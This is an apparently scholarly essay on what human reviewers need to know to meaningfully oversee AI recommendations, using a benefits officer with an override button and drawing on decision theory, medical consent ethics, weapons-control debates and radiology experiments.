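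In some cases, the instrumental value of a choice comes entirely from information. Scanlon imagines a town that has to dig up hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. Nobody wants to breathe in toxic chemicals, so the choice between going out and staying in is useful only because it helps people avoid them. A man who never hears the warnings can still stay at home, but he goes for his usual walk, so having that option does nothing to protect him.

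A choice made without the relevant information keeps some of its demonstrative value. A husband who buys his wife a sealed box without knowing what is in it shows that he remembered their anniversary, but not that he knows what she likes. When the officer approves a refusal, she might show that she trusts the system, but she doesn't show what she thinks of the claim. Demonstrative value can also be negative. Scanlon says that he might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he wouldn't want the result to seem to reflect how he weighed merit against loyalty. The officer might likewise not want the agency's records to present a refusal as her judgment of a claim she never assessed.

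Symbolic value best survives a lack of information. In one of Scanlon's examples, he might order his own meal, even though his friends know more about food, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, applies the idea to medicine and finds no obvious link between how much a patient understands and whether denying her a choice would demean her. Doctors can demean an elderly patient by making her prove that she understands a treatment when younger patients don't have to. On this view, a patient needs a real opportunity to choose, which she lacks if others can overrule her, but she doesn't have to use the information she is given.

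If the agency took the override button away from its junior officers only, they would have reason to feel slighted, even if none of them had ever used it well. But I think enough ignorance would destroy this symbolic value. The button has it because it suggests that the agency trusts the officers' judgement, which is hard to believe once everyone knows that the agency doesn't let them see the files. Until then, an uninformed choice can keep much of its symbolic value after losing nearly all of its instrumental value, which may be part of why people accept faux autonomy.

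### Choices that leave people worse off

Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) that a rational person does not always have reason to prefer more options to fewer. He was opposing a general version of the view that a useless choice is at worst harmless because a person can always ignore it.

Having a choice can be a burden, partly because choosing takes effort. Annegarn, in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, applies Dworkin's argument to parents who can choose to enhance their future child genetically. To decide sensibly, they have to find out whether the technology works, what it involves and which enhancements are available. They also face what Dworkin called "psychic costs", such as worrying about whether they are doing the right thing. Parents had no need for this research, and no such worry, before enhancement was available. Those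 who now decline without looking into it avoid most of the research but still have the worry.

*Against the Right to Die* draws on Dworkin and the economist Thomas Schelling to explain how an option can harm even someone who never makes a mistake. A night cashier is better off if he can't open the shop's safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Opening it at gunpoint may be wise, but having the option still leaves him worse off. The essay also points out that choice brings responsibility, because once people see someone as choosing a state of affairs, they can ask her to justify it. Someone absent from a dinner, for example, might owe an explanation only if she had turned down an invitation.

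The officer has this problem every time she approves a refusal. If the system decided alone, she would have nothing to explain. Because she can override it, she can be asked why she didn't, and she has no good answer, even if approving was the most sensible thing she could do. Both philosophers' points suggest that the choice could leave her worse off than having no choice, because it brings her effort and blame, while its benefit depends on information she doesn't have.

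Scanlon thinks that having had a choice can make people responsible for an outcome they didn't have in mind, but only if the conditions for choosing were good enough. He imagines clicking "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms, then wondering whether he has just promised Bill Gates half his income. Nobody could reasonably be expected to understand that a software update would involve giving away a fortune. By the same reasoning, pointing to the override button is a weak defence for an agency that could easily have shown its officers the file.

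### Measuring the value of information

Decision theory measures how much information adds to a choice. The value of a piece of information, or signal, is the payoff a person can expect from her best choice after seeing it, minus the payoff she can expect from her best choice without it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, write this as R(V) − R(∅). V is the signal and ∅ stands for no signal. If d is a decision, ω is the state of the world and S(d, ω) is the payoff from making that decision in that state, then:

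- R(∅) = the largest value of E[S(d, ω)] that any single decision d can achieve.
- R(V) = the average, over everything the signal might show, of the largest value of E[S(d, ω) | V] that any d can achieve.

E means the expected, or average, payoff, and the vertical bar means "given". The signal lets the person make a different decision for each thing it might show, instead of having to make one decision for all cases.

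Guo and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes have no loss. If the chance of rain is 50%, leaving the umbrella at home has an average loss of 50 and taking it has an average loss of 25, so taking it is the best choice without a forecast. A perfect forecast would reduce the loss to zero, so it is worth 25.

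Now suppose the person has no forecast and can only look at the sky. Clouds would raise the chance of rain to 60%, and a clear sky would lower it to 40%. At these costs, taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above one in three, so she should take it either way. Looking at the sky would change her estimate of the chance of rain but not her decision, so it is worth nothing to her.

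Information can be worthless in this sense, but for an ideal reasoner it can't have negative value if it is free. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954. Good was responding to a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and many more. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence.

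Good's answer was that people can expect to do better by using more evidence. His proof relies on a simple inequality. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility if an experiment has result k. Then:

the sum over k of [the largest f(j, k) for any j] ≥ the largest, for any j, of [the sum over k of f(j, k)].

The left side describes someone who sees the result and then picks the best act for it, while the right side describes someone who has to commit to one act before seeing it. The first person could choose the same act as the second, so she can't expect to do worse. She can expect to do better unless a single act is best for every result.

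The proof assumes that getting the evidence is no burden, that the person updates her beliefs correctly and that she then makes the best choice. Wheeler writes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that people usually explain apparent exceptions by pointing to a hidden burden of learning, such as the time and worry that Dworkin described. A harder problem is that people often have no precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. An officer told only that the system's error rate is unknown may well have imprecise beliefs, so Good's result may not apply to her.

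### A thousand recommendations

Suppose the officer's system recommends refusing 1,000 claims. It is right about 900 of them, and the other 100 applicants qualify. For now, suppose that wrongly refusing a claim is as bad as wrongly paying one.

If the officer approves every recommendation, she makes 100 errors, as many as the system would make without her. If she feels that a responsible officer should sometimes override, and overrides a tenth of the recommendations at random, she will on average correct 10 of the system's errors and turn 90 correct refusals into mistaken payments. That brings her total to 180 errors. If she tosses a coin for every claim, she makes about 500. So without information to tell the claims apart, she makes the fewest errors by never overriding the system.

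Now suppose she can see whether a payslip is missing, and that one is missing in 80% of the wrong refusals but only 5% of the correct ones. If she overrides whenever a payslip is missing, she corrects 80 errors and creates 45 new ones. That leaves 65 errors per 1,000 claims instead of 100, so knowing whether a payslip is missing lets her reduce errors by 35.

But missing payslips might be common among ineligible applicants too. If 20% of the correct refusals are also missing one, the policy still corrects 80 errors but creates 180.

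| What the officer does | Errors she corrects | Errors she creates | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides a random tenth | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides if a payslip is missing (5% of correct refusals) | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| Overrides if a payslip is missing (20% of correct refusals) | 80 | 180 | 200 |

The last row doesn't contradict Good, because an ideal reasoner would ignore the missing payslips and make 100 errors, so the sign would neither help nor harm her. It does harm only when someone wrongly acts on it. This is an easy mistake to make, because a missing payslip is a real reason for suspicion and raises the chance that the system is wrong from 10% to about 31%. But the system is still right more than two-thirds of the time, so an ideal reasoner would still approve the refusal.

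Not knowing what a sign means can also harm her. Suppose she sees the missing payslips but thinks it equally likely that they occur in 5% or in 20% of correct refusals. If she overrides on them, she should expect 132.5 errors per 1,000 claims, the average of 65 and 200, so she does better to ignore them and make 100. If someone told her which figure was right, she would override on them at 5% and ignore them at 20%, and should expect 82.5 errors. Knowing the figure is therefore worth 17.5 errors per 1,000 claims, even though it is a fact about the system and not about any particular applicant.

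She would do even better if she could also ask for the missing payslip, supposing that seeing it always settled the claim. Even with the less reliable sign, she could check the 260 claims with a missing payslip, correct 80 errors and create none, leaving 20 errors. The sign was worthless when she could only approve or override, but it is very useful for deciding which claims to check.

None of this includes her time. If it took her six minutes to find out whether a payslip was missing, checking all 1,000 claims would take 100 hours. With the more reliable sign, that comes to just under three hours for each error avoided. An agency might reasonably think this worthwhile when a mistake costs someone their rent, but not when it delays a small refund.

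### When should she override?

The system makes 100 errors for every 900 correct recommendations, so overriding it whenever a sign appears corrects more errors than it creates only if the sign is more than nine times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right. The more reliable sign meets this test because it appears in 80% of errors and 5% of correct recommendations, a ratio of 16. The less reliable sign fails it because it appears in 80% of errors and 20% of correct recommendations, a ratio of 4.

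The threshold is nine because the system is right nine times as often as it is wrong. If it were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be 99. A sign with a ratio of 16 stops being a reason to override once the system is right more than about 94% of the time, assuming the sign stays equally reliable. So an officer's knowledge of such signs can lose its value when the agency buys a better system.

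Unequal costs move the threshold. If p is the system's accuracy, the general rule is to override when

a/b > [p / (1 − p)] × [cost of overriding a correct recommendation / cost of accepting a wrong one].

If wrongly refusing a claim is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, the threshold falls from nine to three, and even the less reliable sign is worth acting on. Counting a wrongful payment as 1 and a wrongful refusal as 3, the total harm is 300 if the officer approves everything and 240 if the officer overrides whenever that sign appears. If wrongly paying is twice as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold rises to 18, and the officer should ignore even the more reliable sign.

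If wrongly refusing someone is more than nine times as bad as wrongly accepting them, an officer with no information at all should override every refusal, so approving the system's recommendation isn't automatically the safe choice. To work out which choice is safer, she needs to know how often the system is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is, but the officer who sees only a name and a recommendation knows neither.

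Some signs are better than others however bad each kind of mistake is. The more reliable sign catches as many errors as the less reliable one and raises fewer false alarms, so nobody has a reason to prefer the less reliable one. Statisticians call this ranking a Blackwell ordering, after David Blackwell, whose 1951 work Guo and colleagues use to model information. It is useful when people agree about the evidence but not about which mistakes matter most. Many pairs of signs can't be ranked this way, because one catches more errors and the other raises fewer false alarms.

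### What a person adds to the system

The officer's information is useful only if the system's recommendation doesn't already reflect it. If the system had used the payslips perfectly, the officer would not reduce her errors by reading them herself.

Guo and colleagues measure how much a new signal V could add to a set of decisions D. They calculate R(D ∪ V) − R(D), which is how much better an ideal reasoner could do with both than with the decisions alone. If D is the AI's recommendations and V is the officer's judgements, the result is the most her judgements could add to the recommendations. If the two are swapped, it is the most the recommendations could add to her judgements. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a better score on a fixed benchmark suggests an AI's output is more informative on its own, but when an AI assists a person, what usually matters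 is how informative the two are together.

To test their measure, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, and then to revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers showed people six features of each house but disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't easily use them. One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

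People who saw the first model's predictions reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. The difference is small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially. It grew when the researchers also highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked, with reductions of 6.9 points for the first model and 5.3 for the second. A standard explanation of how each feature affected the prediction did no better than no explanation. The researchers designed the task so that the first model would have information that people didn't, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. But it does show that two equally accurate systems can be of different use to the same person.

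They also applied the measure to existing data. For chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and the AI models' predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked. For deepfake videos, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the available information and people's unaided judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions captured only about 30%, so they evidently did not use much of the information they were shown. The formula gives the most that a signal could be worth, and real reviewers may get less from it.

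### What the measure leaves out

So far we have judged the officer's choice by its results. Suppose two officers handle the same 1,000 claims. One approves every refusal without looking. The other reads each file, works out whether the applicant qualifies, and happens to agree with the system every time. Both make the same decisions and the same errors, so the second officer's reading has no effect on the outcomes. Yet the two seem to differ in how far each governed her own decisions.

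One could add a bonus to the payoff for decisions made with understanding. The measure would then favour the second officer, but only because someone had decided in advance how much understanding was worth, a value that decision theory can't determine.

Dworkin thought that choice could have this further kind of value, which he called constitutive because choosing is valuable as part of a life that a person makes for herself. Annegarn quotes him as writing that a life is ours because "it is shaped by our choices, is selected from alternatives". His idea concerns whole lives, and a benefits officer is unlikely to define hers by approving claims. It might still apply to her work if being good at judging claims is part of what she values about it.

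Some philosophers doubt that having options is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that he thinks should hold if it is, and argues that they lead to a paradox. This is a problem for anyone who defends the bare override button as valuable in itself, but much less of a problem for someone who thinks the second officer has something the first lacks, because both officers have the same two options. If an applicant asked why her claim had been refused, the second officer could tell her, while the first could only say that the system had recommended it.

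## What does a person need to know to judge an AI's recommendation?

An officer who reads each file can tell an applicant why her claim failed, but even the officer hasn't read everything that might be relevant. Someone has to choose which facts a reviewer sees, and how many. Doctors have faced this problem for decades, because they can't tell patients everything they know.

### Whose idea of relevance?

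The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard requires whatever doctors conventionally disclose. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant, given her own, possibly unreasonable, idea of what is good for her. A singer may care a great deal about a small risk to her voice that most patients would ignore.

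The professional standard has lost much of its influence in American courts, partly because doctors have no settled convention about what to disclose, and partly because judges thought patients should decide what is relevant. The standard would work no better for AI, because if vendors of decision-support systems customarily supplied one overall accuracy figure, a benefits officer would have everything the custom required and still be unable to judge a claim.

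A reasonable officer would want the file, so the reasonable person standard gives a more sensible result. The individual standard fits her badly because what she needs to know depends mainly on her task. A patient's own values help settle what is relevant because she is the one being treated, but the officer is deciding about someone else's rent under rules she didn't write. If she distrusts people who move house often, she will consider an applicant's old addresses relevant, but that is no reason for the agency to show them to her.

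None of these standards requires full information, which nobody could give or absorb. People who join a drug trial need to know its main risks, but not much about the history of the disease. Even a list of all the very serious risks can make a consent form so long that people no longer understand it. If understanding were all that mattered, doctors should then leave some out. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think disclosure has another purpose, such as accountability. A long technical manual might likewise help an auditor check a vendor's claims without helping an officer who has only a few minutes per case.

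Short, clear disclosures can fail too. Many clinical trial participants don't understand that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce scientific knowledge and not necessarily to treat them. Some philosophers think their consent is still valid if the investigators gave them a fair opportunity to understand. Similarly, the agency may owe an officer only a fair opportunity to understand an applicant's file, and she may be to blame if she ignores it. But that opportunity alone isn't enough for her to judge whether the applicant qualifies.

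Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill have been cited for the less demanding view that patients don't need to hear about every risk in advance, as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. Under this standard, the officer would have much less to read, but she would need some reason to become suspicious, which a name and a recommendation rarely provide.

### Enough to do the job

One way to decide what a person needs to know is to start from her task rather than from what she would like to know. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs self-control, which she lacks if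 she is too tired to pay attention. She needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm. And she needs "epistemic access", which they define as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".

The condition the officer most obviously fails is epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say this may include knowing what the system is doing, what the risks and benefits are, how one can intervene, what each intervention would lead to and which result would be best. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) shortens the list to the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Neither list includes facts about the individual case, but the definition implies that the officer needs them, because the main risk in her job is that an eligible person gets nothing, and she can't spot this without knowing something about the person.

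A person has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, even if she is unsure or ignorant about parts of her situation. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different jobs require different amounts of knowledge. They acknowledge that how much is enough in a given context is an open question, and they don't try to answer it. Someone watching a factory robot may only need to see that a worker is in its way and know where the stop button is. Someone checking an AI tool that assesses university applications needs to know far more. This vagueness is reasonable in a general definition, but an agency needs something more specific to design a screen.

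Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't blame me* that what a person needs to know depends on why she is involved. If her role is to prevent ethically bad outcomes, she needs support in understanding the situation and the AI's strengths and limitations. If it is mainly to improve performance, limited knowledge may matter less. A benefits agency that tells the public that an officer decides every claim is presumably promising more than a small gain in accuracy.

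On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who has causal power, self-control and epistemic access is also morally responsible for the outcome. So an officer who has a working override button but can't see the applicant's file would not be responsible for the wrongful refusals she approves. But their conditions are for effective oversight, and someone can oversee a system effectively without having much autonomy over the decisions. If a warning light came on exactly when the system was wrong, an officer could prevent every wrongful refusal by overriding whenever she saw it. She would arguably know enough to oversee the system effectively, but she would be deciding each claim by the light alone, with no view of her own about any of the applicants.

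When a person gets the information also matters. Sterz and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to conclude that the defendant is dangerous and to notice evidence that agrees with the score. One remedy is to show people the AI's output only after they have made up their own minds. An officer can make up her mind first only if she has the facts of the case, because without them she has nothing to judge until she sees the recommendation.

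### What the debate over weapons adds

Campaigners and diplomats have argued about the same problem with weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. In 2013, the British organisation Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, this included "adequate contextual information", a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack.

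*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for UN delegates, starts from the premise that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that she should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes think a user should understand the outcome she is seeking, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate. Her information must also still be relevant when she acts on it. A photograph of an empty road, for example, is little help once a school bus has turned onto it.

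Situational awareness, as people in this debate use the term, includes knowing what is happening around the weapon. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, treats it as a requirement for self-directed action by humans, machines or combinations of the two. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes a lack of situational awareness from ignorance of the system, and the two need different remedies. Training can teach an operator how a missile's sensors work, but not that there is a wedding in the building today. Similarly, a course on the agency's software would not tell an officer that an applicant lost her job last week.

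Critics complain that the demand for meaningful human control is often too vague to apply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that Article 36 said little about what such control required. Roff and Moyes explain that people had left the details open to encourage discussion and agreement, and they offer their own list only as a working tool. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* finds no consensus on the threshold. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes replacing the concept, broadly defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. An operator could meet that definition while understanding very little of what she oversees.

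Diplomats have not defined how much the operator of an autonomous weapon must understand. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for training in what the weapons can and can't do, but it contains no measure of the understanding required. The United States objected to the word "control", and in March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. People can act in good faith while knowing almost nothing, so this wording would need more detail to rule out operators who press the button in ignorance.

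Wood (2026) shares the complaint about vagueness and agrees that pressing a button without understanding the machine and its surroundings is not meaningful control, but he denies that a person must watch each attack. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving their vehicles. The commander controls the weapon by knowing its limits in advance, even without seeing the vehicle it hits. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

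A manager at the benefits agency could have this kind of control. If she knew that the system misread irregular incomes, she could send all claims from self-employed people to an officer with the full file. She would then direct how the agency uses the system without looking at a single claim. Knowing a system's limits well can therefore make up for not knowing individual cases, but only for the person who sets the terms of its use. It doesn't help an officer who has to approve each refusal and had no part in setting those terms.

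### Signs that a recommendation is wrong

An officer who handles individual claims needs some way to tell which recommendations to check more closely. Buijsman and colleagues hold that autonomy within a skilled domain requires both competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that domain, and authentic values.

They argue that competence depends partly on metacognition, a person's ability to monitor her own thinking. A skilled officer slows down when a claim seems odd. If an AI system's good and bad recommendations look alike, the bad ones won't seem odd to her.

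In their view, she needs "defeaters", which are information that counts against relying on a recommendation. Some give her reason to doubt that the system is reliable in this case, such as a warning that an applicant is very unlike the people in its training data. Others support a different conclusion. Their example is NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids might be addicted to them. It screens a patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who learns that the drugs were for a dog has a good reason to reject the prediction, but the system does not process that information.

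The two sorts of defeater help in different ways. A letter proving that the applicant is eligible settles the claim by itself, while a warning about unusual applicants only gives the officer a reason to look further. Like a missing payslip, the warning is therefore most useful if she can check.

An AI system's own confidence is a poor guide to when a person should doubt its recommendation. Buijsman and colleagues note that small changes to an input can make a system produce wildly wrong outputs with high confidence. They concede that nobody has yet shown empirically that their proposed warnings work. Their case for the warnings rests on the idea of a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a recommendation. If a person can't tell when to be critical, a reliable sign of when to be critical ought to help.

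Such signs help less with authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that the researchers had biased one way or the other. Both the posts and the opinions people gave afterwards tended to reflect the assistant's bias. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% did when it contradicted that opinion.

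Suppose an officer works for years with a system that treats every gap in an applicant's records as suspicious, and she gradually comes to see gaps the same way. More facts about each applicant wouldn't reveal the change, since she would read them with the same suspicion. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could, in principle, become aware of it. So the officer may also need to know about the system's tendencies and her own. She could perhaps learn about her own by comparing her recent decisions with those she made before the system arrived.

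### An explanation is not a second source

When people ask for more information, developers often add an explanation of the AI's output. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines two common types. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, for example that a lender would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A principal-reason explanation names the main factors behind a decision, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". American credit law requires lenders to give principal reasons, and in practice they give no more than four.

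These explanations are meant for the people a decision affects, but an officer could use them too. Suppose her screen now shows that the system recommended refusal because of a large deposit in the applicant's bank account. This helps if the reason is plainly bad. For example, if the deposit was last month's benefit payment, she can reject the recommendation at once.

Imagine two applicants with identical records, each showing the same large deposit. One was paid for work she didn't declare, and the other borrowed the money from her sister. The system has no data on where the money came from, so it recommends refusing both claims and gives the same explanation for each. However accurate and detailed that explanation is, the officer can't use it to tell the two cases apart. The officer needs a fact from outside the records, such as a letter from the sister.

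The NarxCare case works the same way. A perfect explanation of a patient's score might correctly list the dog's painkillers among her purchases, but the doctor would still have to learn from the patient, or from a vet's records, that she has a dog. Buijsman and colleagues think current explanation tools do little to help people spot wrong outputs, and hope that better ones will. Better tools could expose mistakes in how a system uses its data, but they can't supply data the system never had.

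The facts of a case can't fully replace an explanation. An officer with the full file may still not notice that the system keeps flagging people from one neighbourhood. The type of explanation also matters. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations, which focus on whatever is easiest to change, might conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race. An officer who saw only "a payslip would have changed this result" could miss the neighbourhood pattern.

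### Whoever selects the information

Explanations like these contain only a few of the factors a system uses, because a complete list would overwhelm people, so someone has to choose which factors to include. Barocas and colleagues argue that this creates an "autonomy paradox", since a firm that wants to respect a person's autonomy must first make assumptions about what she wants and what she can do.

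Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that she needs a higher income. She finds a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again, because the lender's model also counts time in the current job and she has just started hers. To advise her well, the lender would have had to know whether she could get a raise at her old job, how soon she needed the money, and perhaps whether she was ill or had a new baby. The lender can guess, which is paternalistic even if it guesses well, or it can collect the details of her life, which invades her privacy. Barocas and colleagues regard privacy as a fundamental part of autonomy.

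When a lender explains how an applicant could qualify for a loan, it has to assume some interest rate. It might choose the rate that seems best for her or the one that makes the most profit, and she may not realise that other rates were possible. Firms could offer her several ways to qualify, or a tool for trying out changes, but the more they reveal, the closer they come to disclosing the whole model, which they usually want to keep secret.

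The individual standard in medicine has the same difficulty, because a doctor must know something about a patient to tell her what she in particular would want to know. A doctor can ask, but the designer of a screen for thousands of benefits officers has to guess what they are trying to do. If the designer puts signs of fraud at the top in red and evidence of hardship three clicks away, officers will probably refuse more claims than they would with the order reversed, even though all the facts are available and accurate.

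In *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025) describe how a recommender system that filters information can either increase a person's control over her own decisions or act as "remote control". Taylor thinks that only intended control takes away autonomy, so on that view, whether the system takes away hers would depend on what the designer meant to do. The paradox is troubling because it doesn't require bad intentions, since even a designer who wants officers to decide for themselves must choose what goes at the top of the screen.

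Giving officers the whole file and a search box would reduce the designer's influence, but they would still need to know what to search for, and someone would have taught them that. Everyone has to rely on other people to select information, so it matters whether those people have to act in the interests of those who rely on them.

### Leaving it to a lawyer

Barocas and colleagues make this point with the example of hiring a lawyer. The client hands over important decisions and very private information, and often gets answers she can't understand. Hardly anyone would call this a loss of autonomy, yet few people would think they had gained autonomy by giving a lender the same information and power. One difference is that a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the client's interests.

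Some patients also delegate, asking their doctors to spare them the details or leaving a decision to the medical team or a village elder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is fairly easy to reconcile with autonomy if the patient can change her mind and ask for the details. Bioethicists are usually much less comfortable with a patient who agrees in advance to whatever her doctor considers appropriate. Patients may also be unable to sign away some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial.

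The client in the lawyer's office doesn't need to know much law, but she needs to know what she wants, or the lawyer will have to guess. She should understand which decisions she is handing over, so that she can keep some for herself, such as whether to settle. She also needs grounds for thinking that this lawyer is competent and on her side, such as a licence, a good record and the threat of professional discipline. She has to be able to recognise at least a gross failure, like a missed court date, and to know that she can then find another lawyer.

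If she knows all this, she has decided for herself who will act for her and on what terms, and the lawyer carries out her decision. Like Keren and Lev's patient, she knows what she doesn't know and takes it into account. But if the other side is secretly paying her lawyer, she is wrong about what made it sensible to delegate.

Suppose the agency tells its officer that experts have tested the system and that she should trust it. This is some evidence that the system works, since employers usually have reasons to check. But she meets almost none of the conditions that made the client's ignorance acceptable. She didn't choose the system and can't dismiss it. She may not know whether its developers were trying to reduce mistakes or spending. The vendor probably has contractual duties to the agency, but no duty to her or the applicant like the one a lawyer owes a client. And because she sees only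 a name and a recommendation, she couldn't tell even a gross failure from any other refusal.

Even with better information, the officer's position would differ from the client's in another way. The client is delegating her own affairs, whereas the officer is there because the agency wants a person to check the system's recommendations. If the officer leaves the checking to the system, nobody does it.

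She could still come much closer to the client's position. The agency could give her test results for each type of claim, tell her what the system was built to do, warn her about cases it handles badly and let her read the file whenever she wants. She might then decide, for good reasons of her own, to accept its recommendations on simple renewals. That decision would be autonomous, much like the commander's decision to keep the anti-tank weapon away from farms. But she would have decided to rely on the system for renewals, without judging that this applicant fails to qualify, and an accurate record of the refusal would have to reflect that.

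## Do people make better use of AI advice when they have more context?

Giving the benefits officer an applicant's file helps only if she uses it well. An ideal reasoner can't expect to decide worse by looking at evidence that takes no time or money to examine, but a real officer might misread the file or focus on an irrelevant detail. Researchers have studied how professionals combine AI advice with other facts in radiology, child protection and bail decisions. These studies measured whether people made better decisions, but none measured whether they had more autonomy, which is a separate question.

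### Radiologists with and without a patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients, drawn from 324 cases in Stanford University's healthcare system. They always saw the patient's chest X-ray. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's estimates of how likely each disease was, for others the clinical history, and for others both.

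The history included the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and lab results. The AI had none of this information because it used only the image. The history can settle what is unclear from an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, but without one, cancer becomes more likely.

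No definitive test exists for most of these diseases, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to give a probability for each one, and counted a disease as present if the average was above 50%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the participants' probabilities differed from this standard by 0.22 on average. Seeing the history reduced this error by 4.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The five experts had also read the histories, so the standard somewhat favours participants who saw them.

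The AI's estimates brought no significant improvement on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the estimates did influence the radiologists, shrinking the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that having the patient's history improved radiologists' diagnoses but did not detectably change how much the AI advice helped them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, cited an early version of the experiment as showing that AI predictions lead to more correct decisions only when radiologists also have context. The results in the August 2026 version don't support that reading.

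### Why accurate advice didn't help

Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's estimate helped when it gave a very low probability of disease, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made radiologists less accurate when they had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled out a disease.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. The second is signal dependence neglect. They treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

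The researchers describe how a radiologist updates with this equation:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

Here p is her final probability that the patient has the disease, and "own odds" are the odds she would have given without the AI. L is how many times more likely the AI's estimate is if the disease is present than if it is absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and L is calculated given everything she already knows. In the model that best fits the data, b is 0.26, d is 0.88, and L is calculated without considering what she has already seen.

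Giving the AI's estimate too little weight can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who makes only this mistake, and weighs her own evidence correctly, never makes worse decisions when she has the estimate. She adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Someone who counts the same evidence twice can adjust in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence of disease, with an L of about 3.9. But the radiologist has noticed a shadow on the X-ray and thinks the chance is 50%. If the AI usually gives 60% for shadows like this one, its 30% is lower than usual and should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the 30% as evidence separate from the shadow and gives it a weight of 0.26, she will raise her estimate to about 59%.

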